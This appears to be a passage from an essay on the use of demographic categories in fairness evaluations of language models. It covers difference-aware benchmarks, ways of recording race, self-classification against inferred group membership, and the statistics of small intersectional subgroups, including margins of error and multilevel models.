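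Ignoring groups may even encourage essentialism. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people who overlook past and present discrimination more easily attribute today's inequalities to innate differences. People see these inequalities in daily life whether or not researchers publish figures about them, and those who never hear about the social causes may come up with their own explanations.

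These are strong reasons to record who gets good service, but not to let a model guess an individual user's beliefs from their group.

### Questions with different right answers

A further argument for categories is that treating groups the same sometimes produces wrong answers. American draft law, for example, applies to men but not to women. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring groups.

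Wang, Phan and colleagues created eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four benchmarks concern facts. In one legal question, a shop forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads, and the model must say which item the shop could refuse to allow. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four benchmarks depend on values, such as the view that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. People can reject those values, so the researchers let users choose which benchmarks to apply and advise against averaging the scores.

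Two scores measure different mistakes. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference on which the model picks the correct group:

difference awareness = correct group chosen ÷ all questions with a real difference

Contextual awareness measures whether the model makes distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = correct group chosen ÷ (correct group chosen + distinctions made where there is no difference)

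Suppose a model chooses the correct group on 700 of the 1,000 questions with a real difference, and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 300 of the 1,000 questions without one. Its difference awareness and contextual awareness are both 0.70. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the correct group whenever there is a real difference, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.50 on contextual awareness. A model that never distinguishes between groups would score 0 on difference awareness, though it would get a perfect fairness score on most older benchmarks.

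In late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse. One model's answer changed from correctly stating that women were overrepresented in an occupation to stating that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. Since no single instruction fixed both, a model seems to require knowledge of the particular situation.

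The tests are multiple-choice and largely American, so they may not predict how models handle ordinary conversations. They do show that treating groups identically is the wrong standard for some questions. None of the correct answers depends on members of a group sharing an inherent nature. The hijab answer, for example, depends on a law and a religious practice, and it would change if the law changed.

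### Measuring a gap without implying a shared nature

If categories are worth keeping, researchers need to use them without implying more than the data support. They first have to decide what a category stands for. Hanna and colleagues adapt a classification by the sociologist Wendy Roth that separates several things studies call "race".

| Meaning of "race" | How to record it | What it is suited to studying |
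|---|---|---|
| Identity | An open question about how people describe themselves | Attitudes, voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A choice from a fixed list | Population and disease statistics |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement, based on appearance, speech or surname | Discrimination |
| Reflected race | A question about what race other people take them for | Perceived discrimination |
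| Physical appearance | Features such as skin colour and hair | Discrimination based on appearance |

How a study records demographic categories affects its results. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways of recording race, each of which gave a different picture of inequality in the United States. For a study of whose opinions a chatbot matches, the natural choice is to record how people identify themselves. A study of unequal treatment should also record what the chatbot could detect about the user, since a text-only system has no access to the user's face.

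A general disclaimer about demographic categories does not justify a study's choice of groups. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), which examines how Gemma-2 models handle demographic information, states that demographic categories are socially constructed, then uses two genders and four racial groups as a "methodological necessity". This simplification may be reasonable in a controlled experiment, but the results still cannot apply to anyone outside those groups. It would be more useful to explain why these groups suit the question and who is missing.

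Whenever identity is what matters, people should classify themselves. Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025), in *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*, show what can go wrong with the alternative. They inferred Reddit users' groups from where the users posted, with a score that adds up

ln(1 + number of posts)

over a set of communities used almost exclusively by one group. Someone with 30 posts in one Catholic community scores 3.4, while someone with 10 posts in each of three scores 7.2, because activity in several communities is better evidence of membership.

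Caplan and colleagues checked the scores against statements such as "I'm Catholic". The method worked for six groups but failed for Koreans because the chosen communities were not exclusive enough. Even where it works, it selects people who spend a lot of time in communities devoted to their identity. These people may be more alike than the group as a whole, so a study that relies on them could underestimate the variation within the group.

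Self-classification has drawbacks too. Some people decline to answer, as 44 of the 252 raters in the DICES study did when asked about race. Others belong to several groups, so a form should let them choose more than one. Since people may change their answers over time, researchers should report when they asked.

Researchers should then report how much the groups overlap, because readers who see only two averages may imagine two separate populations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve and the averages are half a standard deviation apart, many researchers would call the difference medium-sized. Yet the two curves overlap by about 80%, and a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other only 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Reporting both figures takes one sentence and makes it much harder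 to conclude that the groups are different kinds of people.

A study should also test other explanations for a gap, but the Berkeley case shows why researchers must be careful about what they adjust for. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of software questions and 60% of questions about welfare benefits well, regardless of who asks them. Software makes up 80% of the questions from richer users and 40% of those from poorer users.

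| | Richer users | Poorer users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software questions answered well | 90% | 90% | none |
| Benefits questions answered well | 60% | 60% | none |
| All questions answered well | 84% | 72% | 12 points |

The gap is zero after adjustment for topic, which rules out the explanation that the model responds to signs of poverty. But poorer users still get good answers less often, and the company can help them by improving the model's answers about benefits. Reporting only the adjusted figure would hide this problem, while reporting only the unadjusted 12-point gap could suggest that the model treats poorer users differently or that something about them makes them hard to help. Reporting both figures and the cause of the gap avoids these mistakes.

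### The cost of finer categories

An obvious response to crude categories is to use finer ones. "Asian women over 60 without a degree" is less of a generalisation than "Asians". But every further division leaves fewer people in each group. Take a survey of 1,500 people, a realistic size given that the PRISM conversations used by Kearney and colleagues came from 1,396. Suppose the researchers want to know what percentage of each group is satisfied with a chatbot. For a percentage near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is

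1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of people)

The table shows how it grows if people divide evenly among the groups.

| Division | Number of groups | People per group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |
| 2 genders | 2 | 750 | ±3.6 points |
| and 5 ethnicities | 10 | 150 | ±8 points |
| and 4 age bands | 40 | 37.5 | ±16 points |
| and 3 education levels | 120 | 12.5 | ±28 points |

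With 120 groups, often called cells, an observed satisfaction rate of 50% in one cell is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 78%. The margin of error for a difference between two cells is wider, at about 39 points. Even if the chatbot served all 120 cells equally well, about six would differ from the overall rate by more than their margin of error by chance, so someone looking for a badly served group would almost certainly find what looked like one.

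Real samples are worse because people aren't divided evenly among the cells. If one of the five ethnic groups makes up 5% of the sample, its 75 members are split across 24 cells, with about three people in each. Reducing the margin of error to five points in every cell would take about 385 people per cell, or roughly 46,000 in all.

Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't solve this. The 252 raters studied by Homan and colleagues produced 101,286 ratings, but only ten of them identified as Indigenous. If ten people each rate 350 conversations, the resulting 3,500 ratings still reflect only ten people's views. Homan and colleagues nevertheless highlight an effect of education among Indigenous raters. Splitting the ten by education leaves only a few at each level, so this result should be treated as a suggestion for further research.

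### Borrowing strength from other groups

Multilevel models can make better use of small cells. A separate average for each cell ignores what the other cells show. For instance, if women, older people and people without degrees all tend to be less satisfied, older women without degrees probably are too, even if the survey reached only a few of them. A multilevel model first predicts each cell's result from these broader patterns, then combines the prediction with the cell's own data:

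estimate = w × cell's own average + (1 − w) × prediction

The weight w depends on how many people are in the cell:

w = n ÷ (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of people, σ² is the variance among people within a cell, and τ² is the variance of the cells' true averages around their predictions. The model estimates τ² from all the cells together. If cells with plenty of data usually match their predictions, τ² is small, and the model gives more weight to the prediction in every cell.

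Suppose 9 of the 12 people in a cell are satisfied, or 75%, but the broader patterns predict 55%. For satisfaction, σ² is about 0.25. If true averages typically differ from their predictions by ten points, τ² is 0.10², or 0.01, and σ²/τ² is 25. The weight is 12 ÷ 37, or 0.32, which gives

0.32 × 75% + 0.68 × 55% = 61%

If the prediction is reliable, the margin of error falls from 28 points to about 16. With 400 people in the cell, the weight would be 0.94 and the estimate 74%, so the estimate for a large cell stays close to that cell's own result. Estimates for small cells draw more on the rest of the data, which statisticians call borrowing strength.

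In tests reported in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), a related method was considerably more accurate than separate group averages, especially for small groups. The paper also checks whether a simpler pattern, such as separate effects of gender and age, fits the data well enough. If it does, evaluators need not describe every combination as a distinct kind of person.

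Homan and colleagues chose multilevel models partly because ratings by the same person tend to be alike, as do ratings of the same conversation. A model that treated all 101,286 ratings as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

The gain in precision depends on the standard model's assumptions. One is that the cells' differences from their predictions follow a single bell curve, so that before seeing the data there is no reason to expect any particular cell to be unusual. Another is that the people in each cell are typical of the group they represent. Twelve older women recruited online may be more comfortable with technology than most older women, and data from other cells cannot show this.

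The first assumption is risky when the purpose is to find groups that a model treats exceptionally badly. Suppose the true satisfaction rate in one cell is 35%, while the broader patterns predict 55%. With 12 people in the cell, the estimate will on average be about 49%, which hides more than two thirds of the real shortfall. The method reduces false alarms, but it also makes a real problem look smaller when it affects only one small group.

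Researchers with reason to suspect that a model serves a particular group poorly should recruit more people from that group. For example, if interviews suggest that a chatbot often misunderstands older migrants, a survey of 385 older migrants would measure their satisfaction to within five percentage points. This survey would need about a quarter as many people as the original sample of 1,500, and would be much cheaper than surveying 46,000 people to fill every cell.
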